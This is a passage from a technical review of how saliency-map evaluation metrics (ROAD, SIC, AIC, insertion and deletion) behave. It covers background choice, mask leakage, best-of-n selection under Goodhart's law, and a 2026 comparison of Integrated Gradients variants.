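Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 100, 100, 120 and 120 and the diagonal ones 90, 110, 110 and 130, the missing pixel becomes $440/6 + 440/12 = 110$. Where neighbouring pixels are missing, their averages depend on one another, so the method solves for them all together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages.

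The small detector network made many more errors on these pictures than on pictures with the average colour. But the check removed pixels at random, which is the easiest case for interpolation because most gaps have intact neighbours. Interpolation turns a large connected hole into a smooth patch, which should be easier to notice.

The ROAD (Remove and Debias) test uses this fill and keeps the original classifier. Rong and colleagues found that, with this fill, retraining hardly changed the rankings of explanation methods. When the test kept the top pixels, the rankings of the eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.09 for the average-colour fill. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds without retraining and 3,903 with it.

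### What this implies for SIC and AIC

The same equation applies to tests that keep the top-ranked pixels, so a bokeh image can leak its mask too. The mask is probably easy to recover, since sharp and blurred areas look different. But mutual information describes what a network could learn from the pictures, and SIC and AIC use a fixed classifier that isn't trained on them. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that ranks pixels so that hiding starts at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A network trained on the masked pictures would learn this code, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs would not have learned to connect a blurred top edge with either class.

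The shape of the restored area can therefore leak the answer to a fixed classifier only if the classifier already associates that shape with a class. A sharp bird-shaped patch on a blurred background is the obvious candidate, though the effect should vary with the scene. The patch's border shows clearly against leaves but hardly at all against a plain sky, which looks much the same when blurred. The worst case would be a camouflaged bird, because restoring exactly the bird would make an outline that is barely visible in the photograph stand out, giving the classifier a new clue. XRAI seems more exposed to this than Grad-CAM, since its segments follow edges in the photograph while Grad-CAM's regions are smooth blobs.

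To detect such a leak, an evaluator could keep the patch's shape and change what is inside it. The scores below are invented:

| Picture given to the classifier | Score for "goldfinch" |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.90 |
| Blurred copy, nothing restored | 0.05 |
| Blurred copy with the bird restored | 0.80 |
| Blurred copy with a bird-shaped patch of sharp leaves | 0.35 |
| Blurred copy with a round patch of sharp leaves, same size and place | 0.04 |

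The two patches of leaves contain no part of a goldfinch, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.04 comes from the outline. Part of the restored bird's 0.80 could also come from its outline. If the bird-shaped patch of leaves had scored 0.04 too, the leak would be negligible for this picture. A proper test would repeat this on many photographs and include patches shaped like other classes.

The second row checks for a different fault. If the blurred copy had scored 0.60 with nothing restored, the classifier would have been recognising the scene through the blur, without any help from the mask. Blur differs from ROAD's fill because blurring averages the pixels that are supposed to be missing, while ROAD's linear imputation calculates them only from the pixels the test keeps.

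The table includes no check of whether the classifier works normally on partly blurred pictures. Its score may be too low because its training included nothing similar, or too high because the unusual input happens to push it towards the class. One way to check would be to further train a copy of the classifier on photographs blurred everywhere except in randomly placed patches. These patches are unrelated to the class, so they give no information about it. A large change in the scores would suggest that the unfamiliar format had affected the original classifier, although the further training could also change which evidence the network uses.

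### Evidence on unfamiliar pictures

An unfamiliar fill can greatly affect a network's accuracy. When Rong and colleagues used the average colour to replace the top 10 per cent of pixels as ranked by IG with SmoothGrad, the original network was right 44.1 per cent of the time. A network retrained on such pictures was right 74.9 per cent of the time, so the pictures still contained plenty of information about the class, whether in the pixels or in the mask. With the linear fill, the two figures were 67.7 and 69.7 per cent. For Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad, the gap was small even with the average colour, at 73.0 against 76.3 per cent, so the damage also depends on which pixels a map picks.

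Their correlation tables also help to separate unfamiliarity from the leak in tests that keep the top pixels, as SIC and AIC do. The second dataset, Food-101, has larger photographs of dishes. Each figure is the correlation between two rankings of the same eight methods:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks, average colour and linear fill | 0.87 | 0.83 |
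| Fixed network, average colour and linear fill | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Linear fill, retrained and fixed networks | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Retrained networks could learn the masks, yet making the masks harder to see barely changed how the methods ranked. The ranking that differed from the others came from the fixed network with gaps filled in the average colour. Only in that test was a network given pictures with flat-coloured gaps without being trained on them. So in the setup closest to SIC and AIC, unfamiliar pictures probably affected the ranking more than leaked masks did. The evidence covers only eight methods from two families, and Rong and colleagues note that the curves on Food-101 are often so close that small differences change the order.

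The experiments in this comparison filled missing areas using the average colour, linear imputation or a generative network, so they do not establish how blur would behave. The generative network's fills looked the most natural, but they sometimes contained invented features, such as new markings on a dog.

### Whether bokeh images are ordinary enough

Kapishnikov and colleagues anticipate the worry about unnatural pictures and reply that bokeh images look like real photographs. They support this with the appearance of their examples, including a leopard whose face is restored before its body. They do not measure whether the classifier responds to such pictures as it does to ordinary photographs.

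The reply is reasonable for some maps. Photographers often blur the background behind an animal, so a classifier has probably seen many such pictures. But a camera blurs by distance, and sharpness rarely stops abruptly partway across a single surface. The comparison fails for a grainy map, since no lens produces thousands of sharp dots scattered over a blur. If unfamiliar pictures lower the scores, they would lower the scores of pixel maps the most, and part of the large lead that region maps have on SIC and AIC could come from their more natural pictures.

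The random map's poor scores in 2019 are decent evidence that the blurred copy doesn't give the answer away by itself. A score for the blurred copy alone would be stronger evidence, because random dots may hide what the blur would otherwise reveal. The random map's poor scores at high information levels could even mean that the classifier handles speckled pictures badly.

A blurred background can also contribute a lot without being enough by itself. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduce SEAMS, a method that searches for a small mask that preserves a network's output. During the search, it fills the unselected area with a mixture of heavy blur and a strongly distorted copy of the photograph. They then tested the finished masks on plain grey and on blur. Over ten images, with masks covering less than 2 per cent of the picture, the average class probability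 was 0.682 on grey and 0.934 on blur. Individual pictures varied widely:

| Picture | Selected pixels on grey | Selected pixels on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |

Trędowicz and colleagues think the gap measures how much a mask relies on the coarse context left in the blur. For the coucal, the same pixels look like a complete explanation on one background and a poor one on the other. But some of the gap may come from the network's trouble with large grey areas, or from SEAMS having optimised its masks for backgrounds containing blur. The comparison covers only SEAMS masks, so it shows that scores change with the background, but not whether blur and grey would rank several methods differently.

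### Rankings on other backgrounds in 2026

Two papers from 2026 tested many methods with both ROAD and a more conventional fill. Neither uses SIC or AIC, but both show how stable the methods' ranking is when the background changes.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proposes Spectral IG, a variant of IG that brings in the photograph's broad structure before its fine detail. The paper reports ROAD because ordinary insertion and deletion can leak information through the mask. It calls its fill a "fixed imputer", which in Rong and colleagues' terms would mean a constant colour, which leaks information. But it also averages results over random seeds for the fill's noise, which suggests noisy linear imputation.

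On ImageNet photographs, Spectral IG came first and Blur IG second out of ten methods on all three networks, whether ranked by the difference between insertion and deletion scores or by the equivalent difference under ROAD. The order below them differed between the two measures. SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the scores on few pixels, dropped from third to eighth on ResNet18, from fifth to last on VGG16 and from third to ninth on InceptionV3.

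Guided IG's advantage over IG again depended on the test. In the ordinary insertion test, Guided IG led on all three networks, for example by 0.314 to 0.256 on ResNet18. In the half of ROAD that keeps the top pixels, IG led on ResNet18 (0.220 to 0.212) and VGG16 (0.256 to 0.220), while Guided IG kept a small lead on InceptionV3. The two tests may differ in more than their backgrounds, so the background might not explain the whole change.

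SEAMS provides a closer comparison, with the same maps, the same networks and the same order of removal. Trędowicz and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and averaged the class probability over nearly the same range of removal, once with a constant colour and once with ROAD's fill. The two networks are the transformers ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. DAVE is an attribution method for transformers, and iGOS++ is another search for a good mask. The figures are percentages, and higher is better:

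| Method | ViT, constant | ViT, ROAD | DeiT, constant | DeiT, ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 80.2 | 71.6 | 85.1 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 81.8 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 76.2 | 65.3 | 81.8 |
| IG | 54.0 | 83.1 | 44.7 | 85.6 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 79.6 | 28.3 | 81.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 65.8 | 45.1 | 71.1 |

The full comparison covers ten methods on ViT and nine on DeiT. IG moves from eighth place to first on both networks, although its lead over SEAMS on DeiT is not statistically significant. Gradient times input moves from ninth to third on ViT. The correlation between the rankings on the two backgrounds is only about 0.19 on ViT and 0.14 on DeiT, so a method's rank on one background is a poor guide to its rank on the other. SEAMS, however, ranks first or second in every column.

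Linear imputation can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels, and pixel maps tend to scatter, so IG's rise does not necessarily mean that the constant colour had been hiding a faithful map. Trędowicz and colleagues checked this on 100 images with a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, using two controls that ignore the classifier, a random scatter of pixels and a box in the centre of the picture. When they kept 10 per cent of the pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's method, the average class probability was 51.6 per cent for the random scatter, 13.5 per cent for the box and 28.3 per cent for IG's top pixels. SEAMS reached 58.8 per cent, only 7 points more than the random scatter.

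They offer another reason for the high scores of methods with signed values, such as IG. The lowest-ranked pixels in these maps count as evidence against the class, so replacing them can raise the probability above its level on the full photograph. This increases the average over the whole range but has less effect when few pixels remain. When the test on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16 kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, IG came fourth on both networks and SEAMS led by more than 17 points.

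ROAD's fill therefore hides the mask but favours scattered pixels, whereas SIC and AIC favour grouped ones because they measure information by file size. The fill would also distort their horizontal axis, because random noise compresses badly. A picture filled in this way could take up more bytes than the original photograph even with most of its pixels missing. To use this fill for SIC or AIC, an evaluator would have to measure the file size before adding the noise or choose another measure of information.

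## Choosing the explanation that scores best

Researchers usually make one map per photograph with a given method and then score it. Baseline exploration-exploitation (*BEE*; Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) instead makes several maps of each photograph, scores them on a chosen measure such as SIC, and keeps the one that scores best. "Baseline" is another word for the reference image in IG.

### How the search works

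Researchers have not agreed on which reference is best for IG, so BEE draws references at random from five types. It also applies IG inside the classifier instead of to the pixels. In a convolutional network it works on the last convolutional layer, and in a transformer on the last layer's attention matrices, which record how strongly each patch of the image draws on the others. The maps are therefore coarse and smooth, like those from Grad-CAM, and a reference is a set of values for that layer:

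- Normal: the layer's actual values for the photograph, plus random noise.
- Uniform: random values within the range of each channel.
- Blur: a blurred copy of the layer's values.
- Constant: one randomly chosen value for each channel.
- Training data: the layer's values for other photographs, averaging the maps from 100 of them.

BEE first learns, from 5,000 training photographs, which type tends to do best on which kind of picture. It repeats these steps:

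1. A second network, which starts as a copy of the classifier, summarises the photograph as a vector $c$.
2. Each type $b$ has a vector of weights with some uncertainty around it. BEE draws weights $w_b$ at random from within that uncertainty and picks the type with the highest predicted chance of success, $\sigma(c \cdot w_b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. It draws a reference of that type, computes the map and measures its score.
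4. It compares the score with earlier ones. A map that beats 80 per cent of them counts as a success with probability 0.8 and otherwise as a failure.
5. It uses the outcome to update the second network and the weights of the chosen type.

The random draw in the second step gives types with few trials a chance to be picked. For a new photograph, BEE draws eight references from the mixture it has learned, makes a set $M$ of eight maps, and keeps

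$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} s(m)$$

where $s$ is the chosen measure. A fine-tuned version also updates the mixture during these eight trials.

Barkan and colleagues estimate that the running time without fine-tuning is about the same as IG's if the hardware can process all eight maps at once. Their estimate includes making the maps but not scoring them. Choosing among eight maps by SIC, with 25 bokeh images per map as in *IDGI*, would take another 200 runs of the classifier.

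### How much the search adds

The researchers tested BEE on ImageNet with three convolutional networks and two transformers. These are the areas for the fine-tuned version and for the best rival method on each network, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Network | SIC, best rival | SIC, BEE | AIC, best rival | AIC, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.792 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.752 | 0.794 |
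| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.696 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.802 |
| ViT-Base | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| ViT-Small | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.645 | 0.684 |

On the first four networks the best rival is Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), an earlier method from the same group. BEE leads in every row, and it also leads on the six other measures in the paper. Further results for ResNet101 separate the effect of the search from that of working in the last layer:

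| Method on ResNet101 | SIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| IG on pixels | 0.547 | 0.519 |
| IG on pixels, with the search | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| IG in the last layer | 0.769 | 0.755 |
| BEE, in the last layer with the search | 0.815 | 0.792 |

Most of BEE's improvement over ordinary IG comes from moving IG to the last layer. But without the search, the last-layer map scores below IIA on SIC and level with it on AIC, so BEE's lead over IIA, its closest competitor, appears to come from picking the best of several maps.

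Picking the best of several maps raises the score even if none of them is more faithful. Suppose eight maps are equally faithful, but their SIC areas vary for other reasons, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the eight would score about 0.043 above the average. BEE's SIC lead is smaller than that on all five networks, and each rival had only one map per photograph. The real spread may be smaller than the 0.03 assumed here, so BEE's lead could still reflect better maps, but the table can't show that it does.

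Trying more references per photograph raises the score further. The AIC area on ResNet101 is 0.780 with 4 references and 0.829 with 64. The search also changes how other methods compare. On pixels, Blur IG has a slightly higher SIC area than Guided IG (0.570 against 0.550), but when both use BEE's search, Guided IG has the higher area (0.753 against 0.722).

The winning reference depends on the measure. These are the shares of ResNet101 photographs on which each type gave the best map:

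| Reference | SIC | AIC | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Blur | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Constant | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Training data | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The same reference wins most often on SIC and on deletion, even though SIC restores pixels, as insertion does. This may be because insertion in this paper starts from a black picture, while SIC starts from a blurred one. Blurred references also rarely win on AIC, which is evidence against the suspicion that the blurred starting picture favors them. However, BEE blurs the values in the last layer, so the suspicion could still be right for Blur IG, which blurs the photograph.

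BEE runs a separate search for each measure, so the eight scores in its row of the results can come from eight different maps of the same photograph. The paper does not report how well the map chosen for SIC scores on deletion. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that people often want one explanation that scores well on several measures, and that combining measures is difficult because their goals may conflict.

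### What "PIC" and "SIC" mean in the paper

In *BEE*'s results, the column headed "PIC", beside those for SIC and AIC, gives the percentage of increase in confidence. Kapishnikov and colleagues used the same abbreviation for SIC and AIC together. The measure in *BEE* multiplies the photograph by the map, which fades low-scoring areas towards black, and counts how often the class score rises. It uses neither blur nor file size. BEE's 48.86 on ResNet101 means the class score rose on almost half of the photographs. *SVD-Fusion CAM* leaves out this measure and its companion, the average drop in confidence, because other researchers had found a flaw in both.

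The description of SIC is more puzzling. An appendix calls it the area under a plot of "entropy vs. information", where entropy is the uncertainty of the classifier's output, but the 2019 curve has the softmax ratio on its vertical axis. Entropy falls as the classifier becomes more certain, from about 10 bits when it gives 1,000 classes equal probability to 0 when it is certain. A good map would therefore raise a softmax curve but lower an entropy curve, yet the paper treats a higher SIC as better.

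Judging by their scores, the researchers appear to have computed the usual SIC and described it loosely. Grad-CAM and IG score 0.769 and 0.547 on ResNet101, close to the 0.760 and 0.515 reported in 2019 for Grad-CAM and black-reference IG on ResNet50-V2. In the same appendix, the researchers also describe lower scores as better on a test where their results treat higher scores as better. It is less clear which horizontal axis they used, because they mention both compressed file size and the fraction of input features, and the choice can reverse a ranking.

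### Training on the measure

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion. The obstacle is that both scores depend only on the order of the regions. A tiny change to the map either leaves the order alone or makes two regions swap places abruptly, so there is no useful gradient to learn from. The researchers replace the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can be, say, 70 per cent inside the top ten. Altered pictures then blend that region with the background in the same proportion, and the scores change smoothly. Apart from a small penalty on isolated bright spots, the training minimises

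$$L = \text{deletion area} - \text{insertion area}$$

They rank the cells of a grid instead of single pixels, because a network trained on pixels could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the classifier. Once trained, the network makes a map in one pass. It can also take a few more training steps on the photograph it is explaining. The strongest rival on the transformer ViT-B/16 is TIS, which measures what happens when subsets of the image's patches are missing:

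| Measure on ViT-B/16 | TIS | *Learn to Rank* | The same, with three extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.638 | 0.611 | 0.649 |
| Average drop in confidence, % (lower is better) | 11.2 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Increase in confidence, % (higher is better) | 45.6 | 36.8 | 42.3 |

With the extra steps, *Learn to Rank* leads on insertion and deletion, the two measures used in its training, but not on the two confidence measures. It also leads on two tests that track accuracy as regions disappear, but these closely resemble insertion and deletion. The confidence measures multiply the photograph by the map, so they depend on the sizes of the map's values as well as their order. The maps may therefore rank regions well and still score poorly on these measures. Schinagl and colleagues themselves call insertion and deletion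 proxy measures that are sensitive to the choice of background.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network on the same two scores and check it with other tests. On ResNet50, removing the 17 per cent of the input that their method ranked highest was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24 per cent for RISE and 31 per cent for IG. The maps also changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as they should. On the difference between insertion and deletion areas, the method came first on three of the four networks but fifth on VGG16. The researchers think it did worse there because their network predicts a map without checking its effect on the photograph in question.

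### Whether to optimise the measure

The argument for choosing the explanation that scores best is that, if a measure captures what the user wants from an explanation, the user should have the one that does best on it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers design explanation methods on other grounds and only afterwards test them on the measures they trust. Møller and colleagues make the argument on the condition that faithfulness, as insertion and deletion define it, is desirable.

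Zhou and Shah also tested whether the winning explanation would do well only on its own measure. They searched for the rankings of words in film reviews that maximised the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss. The resulting rankings beat five established methods on both of these measures and were generally competitive on others. For example, the classifier changed its answer after losing 25.2 per cent of the words in the order found by the search, compared with 28.1 per cent for the best established method.

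In their most informative check, the researchers randomised the labels of the reviews and planted words that gave the new labels away, so a classifier could succeed only by relying on those words. The search found every short insertion. When the planted words replaced common words throughout the review, it found 60 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent for the best rival. An explanation method can't optimise this test directly, because it has no access to the list of planted words.

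The case against is that a score used for selection no longer tests the result independently. BEE picks a map because its SIC area is high and then reports that area as evidence for the map. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) offers a simple model of the problem. A measure $M$ is the sum of the real goal $G$ and a discrepancy $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Choosing the highest $M$ favours a high $G$ but also a high $\xi$. If both follow independent bell curves, the share of the gain in $M$ that is real is, on average,

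$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\xi)}$$

With equal variances, a selected map that scores 0.04 above average would really be 0.02 better than average. The outcome can be worse if the discrepancy is occasionally enormous, because the highest values of $M$ may then occur with lower values of $G$. Choosing among eight maps whose scores fall in a narrow range is probably closer to the first case. Training a network on millions of altered pictures creates many more opportunities for large discrepancies to affect the result.

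In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced an extreme discrepancy between scores and explanation quality. They added a detector to a text classifier to recognise the shortened texts used in the test. When it detected one, the system returned whatever confidence would improve the score. Its answers and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness score for one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and even randomly highlighted words reached 0.65. A very high score is therefore possible without any improvement in the explanation. The result is not evidence that BEE's scores are meaningless, because this kind of manipulation requires control over the classifier, which BEE leaves unchanged.

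A high SIC area for a BEE map shows that restoring the map's top-ranked pixels to the blurred copy brings the classifier's answer back early. Someone who wants only that has good reason to use the search. The area is much weaker evidence that the map is faithful in any wider sense. To test that, researchers would need to choose the map on one measure and report the others, or use planted evidence.

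### Why measures disagree

Checking a map on a second measure helps only if it's clear how the two differ. Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each one, and how it combines the assessments. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ for an input $x$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

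where $\nu$ says which comparisons $\omega$ to make and how much weight each gets, $\ell$ assesses one comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. They express eight existing measures in this form, including the first three here; deletion follows from the same construction as insertion.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The input reduced to the selected region | Score kept, relative to the full input | A single comparison |
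| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Squared gap between the change the map predicts and the actual change | Average |
| Insertion | Blurred copies with the top pixels restored | Class score, higher is better | Average with fixed weights |
| Deletion | Photographs with the top pixels blacked out | Class score, lower is better | Average with fixed weights |

In the paper's example with four features, a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Poolpol and colleagues point to further choices that affect the result, such as the size of the altered patches and whether the score is for the predicted class or the correct one.

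Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are usually not measurement errors, because marking a region can mean either that the region is enough for the answer or that the answer depends on it. Requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning applies, so that has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the score by 4 points, but the notice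 gives the applicant no reason to check whether the record of credit use, for example, is wrong.

The framework includes only measures based on a fixed model's scores on altered inputs. It excludes tests that retrain the network and any view that an explanation must match the model's internal computation. So the finding that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy is partly a result of which measures the framework includes.

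### The claim that SIC and AIC test

SIC is not among the eight measures, and the analysis that follows extends the framework to it; it does not come from the paper. For one photograph, the comparisons are the bokeh images $z_k$, and the assessment is the softmax ratio $r_k$. The combination is the area under the curve. With $u_k$ for the rescaled information level at stage $k$, the trapezoidal rule amounts to a weighted average:

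$$\text{area} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{u_{k+1} - u_{k-1}}{2}$$

At the two ends, where one neighbour is missing, $u_k$ takes its place. Insertion has the same form, but its horizontal axis is the share of pixels restored, so its weights are the same for every map. The weights in SIC depend on how well the bokeh images compress, and therefore on which pixels the map ranks first. The earlier example of a compact map A and a scattered map B, which gave identical softmax ratios, shows how far the weights can differ:

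| Pixels restored | Weight on a pixel axis, both maps | Weight in SIC, map A | Weight in SIC, map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The first row is the blurred copy before either map has restored anything, so it has no information about the quality of a map. Yet it makes up a quarter of map B's weight and less than a tenth of map A's. A search that selects for SIC can therefore raise the area by finding pixels that bring the answer back sooner or pixels that compress better. The maps in BEE's last-layer version are all coarse, which probably limits the gain from compression. That gain could be larger when the search runs on pixels.

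These variable weights still fit the framework, since compressing a picture does not involve the classifier. However, if the file size falls between stages, a weight can become negative, and a better recovery at that stage would then lower the area, which the framework does not allow. The framework also evaluates one photograph at a time, whereas SIC takes medians across many. AIC fits in the same way if the score is the margin between the explained class and its strongest rival, and the assessment is 1 when the margin is positive and 0 otherwise.

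SIC and AIC therefore test whether the top-ranked pixels, with the rest of the picture blurred, become sufficient for the answer before the file has grown much. They do not test whether the answer depends on those pixels.

The photograph of two terriers shows what this leaves out. Let each dog cover 20 per cent of the picture and each face 10 per cent. One map ranks the whole left dog first, then the right dog, then the lawn. The other ranks both faces first, then the two bodies, then the lawn. The scores at 20 per cent are those from the earlier example, and the rest are also invented:

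| Share of pixels restored or removed | Restored, left dog first | Restored, faces first | Removed, left dog first | Removed, faces first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose the information levels are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for both maps, so that compression gives neither an advantage. Dividing the restored scores by 0.90 and taking the area under each curve gives a SIC of 0.85 for the left-dog map and 0.76 for the faces map. The deletion areas, where lower is better, are 0.28 for the left-dog map and 0.19 for the faces map. A search that used SIC would keep the left-dog map, and one that used deletion would keep the faces map.

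For a real photograph of two goldfinches, XRAI produces a ranking like the left-dog map. In this example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, the highest-ranked 3 per cent of the picture covers one bird, and the highest-ranked 10 per cent covers both. If one bird is enough for the classifier to assign the label, that order scores well on SIC, even though removing the first bird might barely change the classifier's output.

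Combining the measures does not settle which terrier map is better. Møller et al. and Schinagl et al. both subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single faithfulness score, and doing the same with SIC in place of insertion gives 0.57 for both maps. The left-dog map is better for finding the smallest part of the photograph that still gets the label "Norfolk terrier", while the faces map is better for finding what to cover up to change the classifier's answer.

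## A 2026 test on transformers and modern convolutional networks

The 2021 and 2023 comparisons of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG used only convolutional networks. In November 2026, Myana, Jha and Wu compared the same methods on newer networks, half of them transformers, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They also proposed Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). ERIG's AIC areas are almost the same as IDGI's, but its maps change much less when the photograph changes slightly.

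### How ERIG divides the score

Like IDGI, ERIG moves step by step from the reference to the photograph and divides each change in the class score among the pixels. IDGI divides it in proportion to the squared gradients. ERIG first puts the squared gradients through a softmax, as a classifier does with its raw scores. With $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of pixel $i$ at step $j$ and $d_j$ for the change in the score,

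$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(g_{ij}^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_{kj}^2/\tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, d_j$$

The researchers derive this formula by finding the most even division (the one with the highest entropy) in which the weighted average of the squared gradients still reaches a chosen threshold. The softmax is the only solution. The threshold determines the temperature $\tau$, but in practice they set $\tau$ directly. They tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3.

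Take the earlier pair of pixels with gradients of 3 and −1, and a second pair with gradients a tenth as large. In each case the score rises by 0.10 in one step:

| Gradients | IDGI | ERIG, temperature 3 | ERIG, temperature 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 0.090 and 0.010 | 0.094 and 0.006 | 0.057 and 0.043 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.090 and 0.010 | 0.051 and 0.049 | 0.050 and 0.050 |

IDGI's shares depend only on the ratio between the gradients, so its two rows are identical. ERIG's shares also depend on how large the gradients are compared with the temperature. When the gradients are large, the largest gets most of the score, but when they are small, they share it almost equally. Myana and colleagues want this because they think gradient spikes are mostly noise on the parts of the path where the class score hardly changes.

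### The AIC areas

The main test used ImageNet photographs and six networks. ResNet101 and EfficientNet are convolutional, MobileNetV4 mixes in some attention layers, and ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3 are transformers. The path methods all took 200 steps, with a black reference where they needed one. The information level was MS-SSIM, as in the second half of the *IDGI* experiments. The paper reports AIC but not SIC:

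| Method | ResNet101 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV4 | ViT-Base | EVA-02 | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.6838 | 0.7882 | 0.6023 | 0.8154 | 0.8735 | 0.8514 |
| Guided IG | 0.5500 | 0.7061 | 0.5837 | 0.6827 | 0.8051 | 0.7208 |
| Blur IG | 0.6348 | 0.8241 | 0.6670 | 0.8273 | 0.8420 | 0.7411 |
| IDGI | 0.6571 | 0.8401 | 0.7223 | 0.9057 | 0.8978 | 0.9074 |
| ERIG | 0.6610 | 0.8323 | 0.7234 | 0.9013 | 0.8907 | 0.9010 |
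| SmoothGrad | 0.4011 | 0.6122 | 0.4087 | 0.5796 | 0.6876 | 0.6066 |

IDGI comes first on four networks, ERIG on MobileNetV4 and plain IG on ResNet101. ERIG and IDGI are never more than 0.008 apart. IG beats ERIG by 0.023 on ResNet101, but ERIG does better there on the paper's other two ranking measures, insertion (0.489 to 0.395) and deletion.

The researchers report an average lead of 0.44 per cent for ERIG across insertion, AIC and deletion, and call ERIG comparable to the strongest rivals. Comparing ERIG with the best rival in each of the 18 combinations of network and measure gives an average lead of 0.46 per cent, close to the published figure. That lead depends on one result, MobileNetV4 insertion, where ERIG is 15.6 per cent ahead. Without it, ERIG trails the best rival by an average of 0.4 per cent. On AIC alone, ERIG trails by 1.0 per cent.

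All the areas are much higher than in 2023. This may be partly because newer networks recognise more in a partly blurred picture, but the axis was probably handled differently too. If the axis started at 0 and the curve added no area below the blurred copy's MS-SSIM, an area of 0.907 would be possible only if the blurred copies had an MS-SSIM below 0.093. The paper gives no blur width, number of stages or number of groups for AIC, so readers cannot check this.

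### Why Blur IG and Guided IG changed places

Blur IG is ahead of Guided IG on all six networks, by between 0.020 and 0.145. In *IDGI*, Guided IG was ahead on all eleven with the same kind of axis. The two papers have no network in common, but each tested a version of ResNet101, as did the 2024 reproduction by Singhi and Kumari. The table also includes a ResNet that Myana and colleagues tested on photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds:

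| Test, AIC by MS-SSIM | Software | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IDGI*, ResNet101-V2 | TensorFlow | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.215 |
| Singhi and Kumari, ResNet101-V2 | PyTorch | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.340 |
| Myana and colleagues, ResNet101 | PyTorch | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.635 |
| Myana and colleagues, ResNet-50 on pets | PyTorch | 0.386 | 0.405 | 0.327 |

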